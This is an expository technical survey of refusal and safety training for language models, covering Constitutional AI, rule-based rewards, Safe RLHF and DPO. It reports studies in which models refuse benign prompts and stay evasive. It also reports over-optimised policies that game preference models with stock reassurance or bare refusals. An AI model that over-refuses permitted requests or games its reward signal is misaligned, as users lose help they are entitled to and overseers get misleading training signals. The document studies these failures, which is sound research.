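Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported in *Constitutional AI*, a follow-up from Anthropic, that crowdworkers had helped make models evasive by rewarding evasive replies to harmful prompts. A model trained on their choices answered "How do we get rid of homeless people?" with "I'm sorry. I won't respond". It also declined to suggest a good career for a woman. After one objectionable question, such models could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

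The researchers wanted a model that would decline to help with harmful requests but always engage with the user and explain its objections. They also wanted to train it without human labels of harm, so they had language models apply a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution. They still used human judgements of helpfulness in training.

The method has two stages. The first produces examples for supervised fine-tuning:

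1. A model trained only to be helpful responds to a harmful prompt. Asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app for the purpose.
2. The same model receives an instruction to identify what is harmful about its response, and writes a critique pointing out that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. It then receives an instruction to rewrite the response without the harmful content. The new version advises against the idea and mentions the legal risk.
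4. The critique and revision repeat, four times in all, each time with a principle drawn at random from a set of 16.

Bai and colleagues did this for 182,831 harmful prompts. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a model wrote the rest. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from every round, together with ordinary helpful answers to 135,296 other prompts. The helpful answers serve the same purpose as the benign term in the loss for supervised refusal training.

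The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones made smaller changes. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In one example, the model had already advised against shoplifting and suggested food banks, but it later criticized its response because talk of illegality might be too intense for young children. Asking for a revision without a critique made little difference for large models but gave worse results for small ones. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques mainly to make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

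In the second stage, a separate language model, the feedback model, replaces the crowdworkers who compared responses for harm. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. The feedback model reads both, along with one of 16 principles for choosing between them, and answers a multiple-choice question about which is better. One principle asks for the less harmful response but warns against choosing one that is too "preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". This gave 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, which the researchers combined with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness to train a preference model. The rest of the process, including PPO and the settings, was the same as before.

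The feedback model's answer is a probability, and using that probability as the training target worked much better than rounding it to a definite choice. The Bradley–Terry formula suggests why. If the feedback model gives response A a probability p of being better, the preference model's loss is lowest when A's score leads by

log( p / (1 − p) )

A probability of 70% requires a lead of about 0.85 points, and 99% requires 4.6. If the target is 100%, no lead is large enough, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

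When Bai and colleagues had the feedback model reason step by step before choosing, its reasoning usually settled on one option, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 100% whether or not the case was clear. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. They got better results by keeping every probability between 40% and 60%, which limits the ideal lead to about 0.4 points.

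Crowdworkers then compared the finished models in open conversations, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the models trained with AI feedback less harmful than those trained with human feedback. The models trained with AI feedback were also "virtually never evasive". One answered the question about homeless people by saying that it was inhumane to view them as something to get rid of, then discussed housing and treatment for mental illness and addiction.

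That comparison favoured the new method, however, because the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The workers whose judgements trained the human-feedback models had received no such instruction. As training went on, crowdworkers rated the human-feedback model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness as less and less harmless, which Bai and colleagues attributed to growing evasiveness. Yet the same model kept becoming less harmful on a separate measure, which scored responses to 64 hand-picked prompts from 0 to 4 for harmfulness. The head-to-head ratings therefore reflect the manner of a refusal as well as its safety, and they support the claim that Constitutional AI produced less evasive models more strongly than the claim that it produced safer ones.

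Over-optimisation also occurred with AI feedback. Policies trained too much responded harshly to users or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies to harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory responses and using many principles instead of one both seemed to help, but the researchers judged this by reading samples. Such reassurance, like "I can't answer that", can exploit a preference model whether humans or AI supplied its labels.

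### Rule-based rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the feedback model to decide what counts as harm. In the OpenAI paper *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues argued that a developer with a detailed content policy needs closer control over which prompts a model refuses and how it words the refusal. They had also had problems with human labels. In one experiment, some annotators favoured responses that gave users at risk of self-harm the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not help people elsewhere.

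The method first assigns each type of request one of three responses. Requests such as those for criminal advice should get a hard refusal, which briefly apologizes and says the model can't help. Requests about self-harm should get a soft refusal, which declines but acknowledges the user's emotional state. All other requests should get a full answer, including ones that mention harmful material for a legitimate purpose, such as classifying or translating it.

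Mu and colleagues then broke each ideal response into statements that are either true or false, which they called propositions. Examples are that the response contains a short apology, that it states an inability to comply, that it criticises the user's morals, and that it answers at least part of the request. A grader, which is a language model with written instructions and examples, estimates the probability that each proposition is true. A simple formula adds these judgements to the score from an ordinary preference model trained only on helpfulness:

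R(x, y) = R_helpful(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Each feature φ is the probability either that one proposition is true or that the response belongs to a broader class, such as "ideal" or "contains disallowed content", and each w is a weight. There were 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for full answers. PPO then trains the policy on the combined reward.

To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four responses of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that called for a hard refusal, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and a harmful answer. They then minimised a hinge loss, averaged over pairs in which response a should rank above response b:

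L(w) = max( 0, 1 + R(x, b) − R(x, a) )

Suppose the helpfulness model gives a harmful answer 3 points and a good refusal 1 point, which gives a loss of 3. If the rules add 1.5 points to the refusal and subtract 1.5 from the harmful answer, the totals become 2.5 and 1.5, and the loss falls to zero. A larger bonus would not reduce the loss further, so the rules correct the ranking without overriding the helpfulness score. When Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand instead, the models generally refused more benign prompts.

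Of the methods discussed so far that learn from judgements, this one comes closest to rewarding refusal directly, because the reward includes a term for stating an inability to comply. On benign prompts, the same term lowers the reward. The method needs an accurate grader. On 518 responses that the researchers labelled by hand, accuracy rose from 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest. Policies trained with small graders refused more benign prompts than those trained with large graders, but were about as safe.

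Mu and colleagues compared this method with a model trained on human comparisons of responses to the same safety prompts. Their first version of that model refused every benign prompt in the evaluation because the comparisons included too few examples of refusals ranked as bad responses. Only a third of the benign prompts had a refusal among the lower-ranked responses, so across the whole dataset refusals appeared as good responses three times as often as bad ones. As a result, the preference model gave needless refusals almost the same score as helpful answers, even though safety comparisons made up only 1% of its training data.

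The preference data had the same problem of a missing benign term, because it included benign prompts but its comparisons did not show that refusing them was wrong. The researchers fixed this by adding a refusal as a poor response to every benign prompt, and used the corrected model as their baseline. The table gives the results for their largest models, in percent. People judged the responses in the first two numeric columns, and an automated grader judged the rest. WildChat is a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, from which the researchers took 790 unsafe prompts.

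| Source of safety training | Safe responses | Benign prompts answered | Safe responses, WildChat | Benign prompts answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpful-only) | 93.6 | 98.1 | 69.3 | 99.5 |
| Human comparisons | 100.0 | 84.7 | 99.8 | 95.5 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 99.5 |

Mu and colleagues combined the first two columns into an F1 score, which is high only when both figures are high. Rule-based rewards scored 97.1, human comparisons 91.7 and the helpful-only model 95.8. The helpful-only model beat the one trained on human judgements of safety, even though it had no safety training, because the first column counts all responses and 283 of the 353 prompts were benign. An automated filter had flagged all the WildChat prompts as unsafe, and nearly a third of the helpful-only model's responses to them were unsafe.

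The table shows a trade-off between safety and over-refusal. The model trained with rule-based rewards scored about 4 points lower on WildChat safety than the model trained on human comparisons, but its over-refusal rate in the human evaluation was about 3%, compared with 15%. A developer worried about rare but severe harms might still choose the human-trained model. Changing the balance of harmful and benign prompts during training also traded safety against over-refusal, so part of the difference may be due to tuning. The human evaluators were members of the research team, although they did not know which model had written each response.

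The rules could also correct a preference model that was already too cautious. When the researchers added them to the one trained on human comparisons, the share of benign prompts that a medium-sized policy model answered rose by about 16 percentage points. The rules are also quick to update, because fitting their weights takes a few minutes on a laptop, whereas a change in content policy can make thousands of human labels obsolete. The drawback is that a model now makes judgements that people used to make, which Mu and colleagues warned could magnify that model's biases.

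### Written principles in use

Both methods moved beyond research. OpenAI wrote in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, a post about the same work, that it had used the rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to use them in later models. By 2025, OpenAI had found other uses for its written rules. Its deliberative alignment method trains models to reason about the rules before they answer, and Yuan and colleagues use category-specific rules to judge whether any answer, including a refusal, is safe.

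Anthropic began training its Claude models with Constitutional AI in 2023. In an early post on Claude's constitution, the company described the same two stages as the 2022 paper, critique and revision followed by reinforcement learning from AI feedback. When it announced a new constitution in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its approach had "evolved significantly" and that the document now plays a more central part in training. Claude uses the constitution to write conversations in which its principles might matter, write responses that follow them, and rank possible responses, so a single document can shape both supervised fine-tuning and the training of a preference model.

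Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access Claude models and notes that some models built for specialised uses don't fully fit it.

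## Harmlessness as a constraint in Safe RLHF

Mu and colleagues combined helpfulness and safety into one score by fitting weights to example responses. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues at Peking University instead set a limit on average harm and let training find the weight.

### Separate labels for help and harm

Bai and colleagues found a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, and this tension also affects annotation. Crowdworkers asked to pick the better response overall must decide how much each quality counts, and different workers will decide differently.

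Dai and colleagues had workers first check each prompt and response together against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime, self-harm and animal abuse. Workers labeled a response "safe" only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan ranks higher for helpfulness, but a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness and is the only one of the two labeled safe.

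Annotators agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. Their agreement with the researchers also improved, from below 80% to at least 90% in spot checks. The gain is useful but modest, since the 70 annotators, screened from about 200 candidates, still disagreed on safety about a third of the time.

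### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary preference model, which gives each response a reward R. The harm rankings and safety labels train the cost model, which gives each response a cost C that is higher for more harmful responses.

Since rankings alone can't set a threshold for harm, Dai and colleagues added the safety labels to the loss. For a pair of responses, it is

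L = −log σ( C(worse) − C(better) ) − log σ( s(worse) × C(worse) ) − log σ( s(better) × C(better) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), "worse" means more harmful, and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual ranking loss. The other two fall when harmful responses have costs above zero and safe ones have costs below it.

Suppose both responses in a pair are labeled safe, but the cost model scores them at 2 and 1. The ranking term is 0.31 and the whole loss is 3.75. Lowering both scores by 4 points moves them to the safe side of zero, where they match the labels, and cuts the whole loss to 0.49. The ranking term doesn't change, because the scores are in the same order and the gap is still 1.

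This is equivalent to comparing each response with an imaginary one that lies exactly on the line between safe and unsafe and has a cost score of 0. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the probability that the response is more harmful than the imaginary one.

To test the design, Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on the first round's rankings without the safety labels. It correctly picked the more harmful of two responses 69.5% of the time, but its scores, split at zero, matched the safety labels only 55.4% of the time. The full cost model scored 74.47% and 95.62% on the same measures. When they instead used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less during training. The labels set the threshold between safe and unsafe, and the rankings show which of two unsafe responses is closer to being safe.

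### From every response to the average

The goal that Dai and colleagues started from is strict:

maximise E[ R(x, y) ], subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y

No ordinary language model can meet this condition exactly, because it gives at least a tiny probability to every possible string of tokens, including harmful ones. Reinforcement learning also sees only a sample of responses, so it can't check the rest. The researchers replaced the condition with one on the average:

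J_R(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ]

J_C(θ) = E[ C(x, y) ] + d

maximise J_R(θ), subject to J_C(θ) ≤ 0

The number d sets how strict the limit is. With d = 0, the average cost must be at most 0, and with d = 3, it must be at most −3.

A standard technique, the Lagrangian method, turns this into a problem without a separate constraint:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_R(θ) + λ × J_C(θ)

If a policy breaks the limit, J_C is positive and raising λ can make the expression arbitrarily large, so that policy can't be the minimum. If a policy stays within the limit, the expression is largest when the second term is zero. This leaves −J_R, and minimising −J_R is the same as maximising helpfulness.

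In practice, training alternates between the policy and λ. The policy takes a PPO step that raises R − λC, and then λ changes according to

ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α × λ_old × J_C

where α is a learning rate and a moving average of recent costs stands in for J_C. When responses are too harmful on average, λ rises, and when they are within the limit, it falls. With α = 0.01 and J_C = 5, one update moves λ from 1 to 1.05, or from 4 to 4.89. Working with the logarithm keeps λ above zero, but it also means that λ recovers slowly once it has become very small.

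Safe RLHF divides the policy update by 1 + λ, so a large λ changes the balance between reward and cost without making the steps much larger. At λ = 4, reward has a weight of 20% and cost 80%. Training also includes a KL penalty and more supervised training on Alpaca's instructions.

### How λ produces refusals

Whether the policy refuses depends on λ and on the scores given to refusals and answers. In the invented example below, a refusal always has a reward of −1 and a cost of −4. Complying with a harmful prompt has a reward of 3 and a cost of 5, and answering a benign prompt has a reward of 3 and a cost of −3. The last three columns give R − λC.

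| Prompt and response | R | C | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refusal | −1 | −4 | −0.2 | 3 | 19 |
| Harmful, compliance | 3 | 5 | 2 | −2 | −22 |
| Benign, refusal | −1 | −4 | −0.2 | 3 | 19 |
| Benign, answer | 3 | −3 | 3.6 | 6 | 18 |

At λ = 0.2, the best policy complies with both prompts. At λ = 1, it refuses the harmful one and answers the benign one, as the developer wants. At λ = 5, it refuses both. On the harmful prompt, refusal scores higher when −1 + 4λ exceeds 3 − 5λ, which requires λ above about 0.44. On the benign prompt, it scores higher when −1 + 4λ exceeds 3 + 3λ, which requires λ above 4. The benign answer is safe, but the refusal has a slightly lower cost, and a large enough λ makes that difference outweigh the loss of helpfulness.

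A constraint on average cost lets a policy comply with some harmful prompts if its other responses have low enough costs. Using the same numbers, suppose half the prompts are harmful and the policy answers all the benign ones. If it complies with a share p of the harmful prompts, its average cost is −3.5 + 4.5p. A limit of 0 therefore allows it to comply with up to 78% of them, and the best policy will reach that limit because compliance earns more reward. If 90% of the prompts are benign, the policy can comply with every harmful one.

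A stricter limit helps up to a point. With equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, a limit of −3 lets a policy comply with only 11% of the harmful ones. But to meet a limit of −3.8, the policy must refuse every harmful prompt and 60% of the benign ones. The right limit therefore depends on the mix of prompts and on how far below zero the cost model scores a typical safe answer, neither of which reflects how much harm a developer is willing to accept.

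### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, which gave both safe and harmful responses to sensitive prompts. They trained it in three rounds, producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round they sampled responses from the latest model, had workers label them, trained new reward and cost models, and ran reinforcement learning. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current model and added the prompts that worked to the prompt set. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Between 27% and 30% of the prompts in each round were unrelated to safety.

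The share of responses that workers labeled harmful fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for Beaver-v3. Human evaluators also compared the models' responses directly, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings. Beaver-v3 was rated 363.86 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 237.98 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, evaluators would prefer Beaver-v3 about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. When GPT-4 judged the responses instead, the helpfulness gain was smaller, at 244.91 points, and the harmlessness gain slightly larger, at 268.31.

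In a comparison with ordinary RLHF, workers answered only one overall question about the responses from the first round. The resulting model became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

The researchers also tested seven fixed weights on cost (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100) in place of the changing λ. The smallest two and largest three improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF on both. In theory, though, a fixed weight equal to the value at which λ settles would have the same best policy, and the researchers tested no weights between 2 and 5. The result is good evidence that updating λ saves a search for the right weight, but weaker evidence that no fixed weight would do as well.

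In response to an attack prompt about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 said it could not answer but then suggested a small concealed knife or a semi-automatic gun. Beaver-v3 refused without naming a weapon. Asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 gave several, while Beaver-v3 refused on the grounds that education should be open to everyone. The researchers counted Beaver-v2's answer as a successful attack, but a student preparing for a debate might reasonably want it. The researchers did not report how often their models refused benign prompts, so the fall in harmful responses may have come with some over-refusal.

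The researchers built their own evaluation set from prompts written for the 14 categories, prompts from public datasets that they had kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks. It therefore resembled the training data more closely than an outside test would. All the experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and single exchanges rather than longer conversations, and they give little evidence of how the method would work on a much larger model.

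### Safe on average, unsafe in particular

The first serious criticism concerned the average. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, pointed out that a response with a cost of −10 can cancel out one with a cost of 5. They called this "safety compensation" and proposed penalising only the harmful part of each response's cost:

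R(x, y) − λ × max( C(x, y), 0 )

A very safe response can no longer offset a harmful one. In the invented example, refusing the harmful prompt scores higher than answering it once λ exceeds 0.8. Refusing the benign prompt never scores higher, because both the refusal and the answer have a penalty of zero. This removes the incentive to replace a safe answer with an even safer refusal. But this depends on the cost model being accurate. If it wrongly gives the benign answer a cost of 1, refusing scores higher again once λ exceeds 4, and in this method λ can rise to a cap but never falls.

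Peng and colleagues tested the released Beaver-v1 and applied Safe RLHF to a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B. They used the cost model from training to score responses to one set of prompts, and GPT-4o to judge responses to another.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF, round 1 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
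| Alpaca-7B | Rectified penalty | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Instructions only | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Rectified penalty | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost far below the limit of 0, yet the same cost model classified almost a quarter of its responses as unsafe. In a separate experiment, Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B five times with the average constraint and five times with the rectified penalty. By the end of training, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe under the average constraint, compared with only a few under the rectified penalty.

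The GPT-4o figures are compatible with the 2.45% that Dai and colleagues reported, because they come from the first-round model and a different set of prompts. They may also understate safety, because GPT-4o was told to score responses on both harmlessness and following the user's instructions, which could lower the score of a flat refusal. The two methods also used different learning rates on Llama, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the results show that the method's benefits extend to a second model, and that one round of it leaves many harmful responses.

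### Doubts about the cost model

The constraint's reliability depends on the accuracy of the cost models' scores. In later rounds, the models' agreement with the safety labels fell from 95.62% to about 85%, so they misclassified roughly one response in seven.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the design itself is flawed. With k responses to a prompt there are k(k − 1)/2 rankings but only k safety labels, so they expect the rankings to outweigh the labels and give some safe responses scores above zero. That count doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which includes both responses' labels in every pair, so labels appear twice as often as rankings however many responses there are.

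The tests by Pandit and colleagues are harder to dismiss. They generated 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model and scored them with its cost model, which rated only 94 as safe. Human experts judged at least 714 to be safe. One response the cost model rated unsafe told a novelist that picking a lock realistically takes a lockpick, and suggested calling a locksmith. The cost model also correctly classified only 7% of one set of responses to XSTest's benign and harmful prompts, and 32% of another. Human judges correctly classified 89% and 92%.

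Pandit and colleagues conclude that the cost model reacts to words such as "dangerous" instead of to meaning. This is plausible, but a score as low as 7% means that the model rated almost every response unsafe, which would also happen if its zero point were wrong for these prompts. Either fault would lead to over-refusal if training relied on the cost model, because safe answers would count as violations.

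The alternative method uses a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, and applies a fixed penalty only when the average cost exceeds the limit. On 1,172 prompts, including attacks, people judged the new model's response less harmful 677 times and the Safe RLHF model's 455 times. They judged the new model's response more helpful 602 times and the Safe RLHF model's 503 times. Because the penalty still depends on the average, safe responses can still offset harmful ones.

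The labels also mark any content that could be used maliciously as unsafe, whatever the user's intent, which makes refusals of dual-use prompts more likely. Safe responses can also be poor ones. When asked how to launder money through a business, the Safe RLHF model condemned the idea and then began to explain how to do it. The new model falsely claimed that laundering money through a business is impossible because it is illegal.

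### Guarantees and worst cases

Even a constraint on the average can fail unnoticed, because training estimates the average from a limited number of responses. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a margin for error during training and then test the finished model on prompts that they have held back. The model passes only if

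average cost + t × (standard deviation / √n) ≤ limit

where n is the number of test responses and t depends on the level of confidence. Suppose the average cost is −0.5, the standard deviation is 10 and the limit is 0. At 90% confidence, the left-hand side is about −0.3 with 4,000 responses, so the model passes. With 100 responses it is about 0.8, and the method returns no model at all.

In a single run at each limit on Llama-3.2-3B, the new method and Safe RLHF both met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only the new method met −9 and −12. In 30 runs on a smaller model with a limit of 0, the new method never returned a model that broke the limit. The guarantee assumes that users' prompts will resemble the test prompts, which won't be true if people start looking for new attacks.

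The researchers also trained the cost model on rankings alone, leaving the safety labels out of its loss. Without the labels, a cost of 0 doesn't necessarily mark the line between safe and unsafe responses, so a model can satisfy the constraint and still produce harmful responses at a high rate.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, addresses rare but severe harm, which an average can hide. If 98 responses cost −10 and two cost 20, the average is a safe −9.4, but the worst five responses average 2. The paper's method sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest and measures how much lower the new model's costs are than the original model's at each position. A developer can weight every position equally or concentrate on the worst responses.

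They trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings. Their cost model classified 55% of the starting model's responses as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 88% to 97% for the new versions. The version that scored 97% put all its weight on the highest-cost responses, but the reward model rated it less helpful than Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, GPT-4o-mini preferred that version 28.6% of the time and Safe RLHF 24.9%, with ties in the rest. The version with equal weights did slightly worse than Safe RLHF. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, so focusing on the worst cases looks promising but has not yet shown a large benefit.

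The λ updates can also make training oscillate. While responses are too harmful, λ keeps rising, and by the time average harm is within the limit, λ may be larger than necessary. The policy then becomes too cautious, λ falls, and harmful responses return. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows that in a simple problem of this type, updating both variables at the same time makes them spiral away from the solution. Standard methods, including Safe RLHF, guarantee convergence only for the average over all the steps, but developers release the last model. Li and colleagues propose updates that anticipate the next change, and prove that the last policy then converges in an idealised setting and comes close to the best one in a more realistic setting. In practice, Dai and colleagues compared models from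 different points in training, using their scoring models and a small human evaluation, and picked one that had not gone too far.

*Every Sample Counts* (2026) again sets a separate condition for each prompt, but on refusal instead of cost. The probability of a refusal must be high on every unsafe prompt and low on every safe one, while the objective keeps the model's behaviour on benign data close to a reference. This fits the common description of refusal training much better than Safe RLHF does, and it explicitly limits over-refusal. It is also less flexible, because a harmless answer to an unsafe prompt satisfies the constraint only if it counts as a refusal.

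Other work keeps the trade-off between reward and cost but changes where it applies. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that handle images as well as text. The original process required about $70,000 for annotation and $120,000 for training equipment, and each round took about three weeks of labelling and checking. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids retraining the main model by applying the trade-off while the model generates text. SafeDPO, from Kim and colleagues, replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training on pairs of responses.

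## Training directly on pairs of refusals and harmful answers

Safe RLHF needs a reward model and a cost model to score new responses that the policy generates throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs only a fixed set of response pairs and a frozen copy of the original model. To train refusals with DPO, developers use pairs in which the preferred response is a refusal of a harmful prompt and the rejected one is a harmful answer. DPO therefore directly lowers the probability of a harmful answer, which supervised fine-tuning on refusals does not do.

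### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the formula for the best policy under RLHF's KL penalty, writing the penalty's weight as β. Rearranging that formula gives the score in terms of the policy:

s(x, y) = β × log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β × log Z(x)

where π* is the best policy, π₀ is the original model and Z(x) makes the probabilities of π* add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Putting the model being trained, π_θ, in place of π* and fitting it to the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss:

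L = −log σ( β × log( π_θ(r | x) / π₀(r | x) ) − β × log( π_θ(h | x) / π₀(h | x) ) )

Here r is the refusal, h is the harmful answer, and σ is the same function as in the cost model's loss. Each β × log term acts as a score for its response, so the policy also serves as the preference model.

In theory, DPO reaches the same policy as RLHF with a preference model fitted to the same comparisons, provided the comparisons cover the responses the model might give. A real dataset has one or two pairs per prompt, and the loss contains no term for any other response.

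### Reading the gradient

The gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β × w × [ ∇log π_θ(r | x) − ∇log π_θ(h | x) ]

w = σ( score of h − score of r )

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the first term in the brackets raises the refusal's probability and the second lowers the harmful answer's. The multiplier w measures how badly the model's own scores rank the pair. It starts at 0.5, when the model is identical to the original, and shrinks toward zero as the refusal's score rises further above the harmful answer's. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this multiplier could cause the model to degenerate.

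A larger β makes the push fade sooner. The gap between the two log-probabilities must widen by about 29 before w falls to 0.05 when β = 0.1, but only by about 6 when β = 0.5.

### How the loss can fall while the refusal becomes less likely

The loss depends on how much the refusal's log-probability changes relative to the harmful answer's, not on the refusal's own probability. Suppose β is 0.1, and training lowers the refusal's log-probability from −20 to −25 and the harmful answer's from −15 to −35. The harmful answer's has fallen by 15 more than the refusal's, so the number inside σ rises from 0 to 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.20, even though the refusal is now about 150 times less likely than before. The loss would be the same if the refusal's log-probability had risen from −20 to −5 and the harmful answer's had stayed at −15.

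We can't tell from these numbers whether the model now refuses more often. Even before training, the two responses together had a probability of about one in three million. Nearly all the probability was on other responses, including refusals with different wording and other harmful answers, and the loss doesn't constrain how training redistributes that probability.

It may seem odd that the refusal can become less likely when one term of the gradient pushes it up. The reason is that both responses depend on the same weights. If g_r and g_h are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a small training step changes them in proportion to

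refusal: |g_r|² − g_r · g_h

harmful answer: g_r · g_h − |g_h|²

The gap between the two log-probabilities changes in proportion to |g_r − g_h|², which is never negative. But the refusal can become less likely, because lowering the harmful answer's log-probability can lower the refusal's too. If |g_r|² is 4, |g_h|² is 16 and g_r · g_h is 6, the refusal's log-probability falls by 2 units and the harmful answer's by 10.

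*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and shows that it can happen with a single prompt and one-word responses. Training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. "No" and "Never" are so similar that the difference between them has little to do with being negative, so training on that difference can favour a word with the opposite meaning.

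The researchers then tried to strengthen refusals in two chat models that already refused most harmful prompts. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge ranked refusals above other responses, and a reward model broke ties. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The data did not reward helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between helpfulness and safety does not explain the drop.

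The drop came mostly from the choice of pairs. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals also did damage. Keeping only the 5% of pairs whose responses differed most, by a measure based on the model's internal representations, prevented the drop. Adding an ordinary supervised term to the loss also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal more. DPO also worked on a set of human-labelled responses, where the preferred responses became more likely. DPO therefore risks lowering the probability of refusal but doesn't always do so, and pairing a clear refusal with a clear harmful answer reduces the risk.

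### What developers have found

DPO's training statistics can look good even when the model hasn't learned to refuse. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes three attempts to teach refusal with DPO, none of which stopped the model from complying. In one attempt, DPO's accuracy statistic counted nearly every training pair as correct, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful prompts. The statistic counts a pair as correct if training has made the refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer, even if the harmful answer is still the more likely of the two. The report attributes the failure to a small dataset and the model's strong initial tendency to comply, and recommends checking what the model writes.

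*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared training on refusals written by people with training on refusals the model wrote itself when instructed to decline. The model assigned low probability to the human-written refusals, and training on them inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other skills. Training on its own refusals taught it to decline unsafe requests without these effects. The report gives no figures for the comparison, but the result is consistent with response drift in supervised fine-tuning.

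Many preference datasets aren't about refusal, and training on them with DPO can weaken it. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained models on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. Refusal of harmful prompts fell by 9.1 percentage points overall, and by 15.5 points on the unsafe half of XSTest. In a version of the model whose late pretraining included safety data, refusal fell by 6.8 points overall.

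Even training on pairs ranked for safety may not make a model reliably safe. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025), a Mistral model trained with ordinary DPO on the Safe RLHF project's safety rankings responded safely to only 45.2% of harmful requests. A variant of DPO that emphasised the first tokens of each response raised this to 82.1%.

### Splitting the objective in two

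Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argued that a loss based on the gap is a poor fit for refusal. The multiplier w shrinks as soon as the harmful answer has become much less likely, and the upward push on the refusal shrinks with it. Their method, DOOR, gives each goal its own term:

L = −log π_θ(r | x, start of h) − (2/β) × log σ( −β × log( π_θ(h | x) / π₀(h | x) ) )

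The first term is supervised fine-tuning on the refusal, with the first few tokens of a harmful answer placed before it so that the model learns to refuse even after it has begun to comply. The second term decreases as the harmful answer becomes less likely than it was under the original model. Researchers call this unlearning, though making one answer unlikely doesn't show that the model has lost the underlying knowledge.

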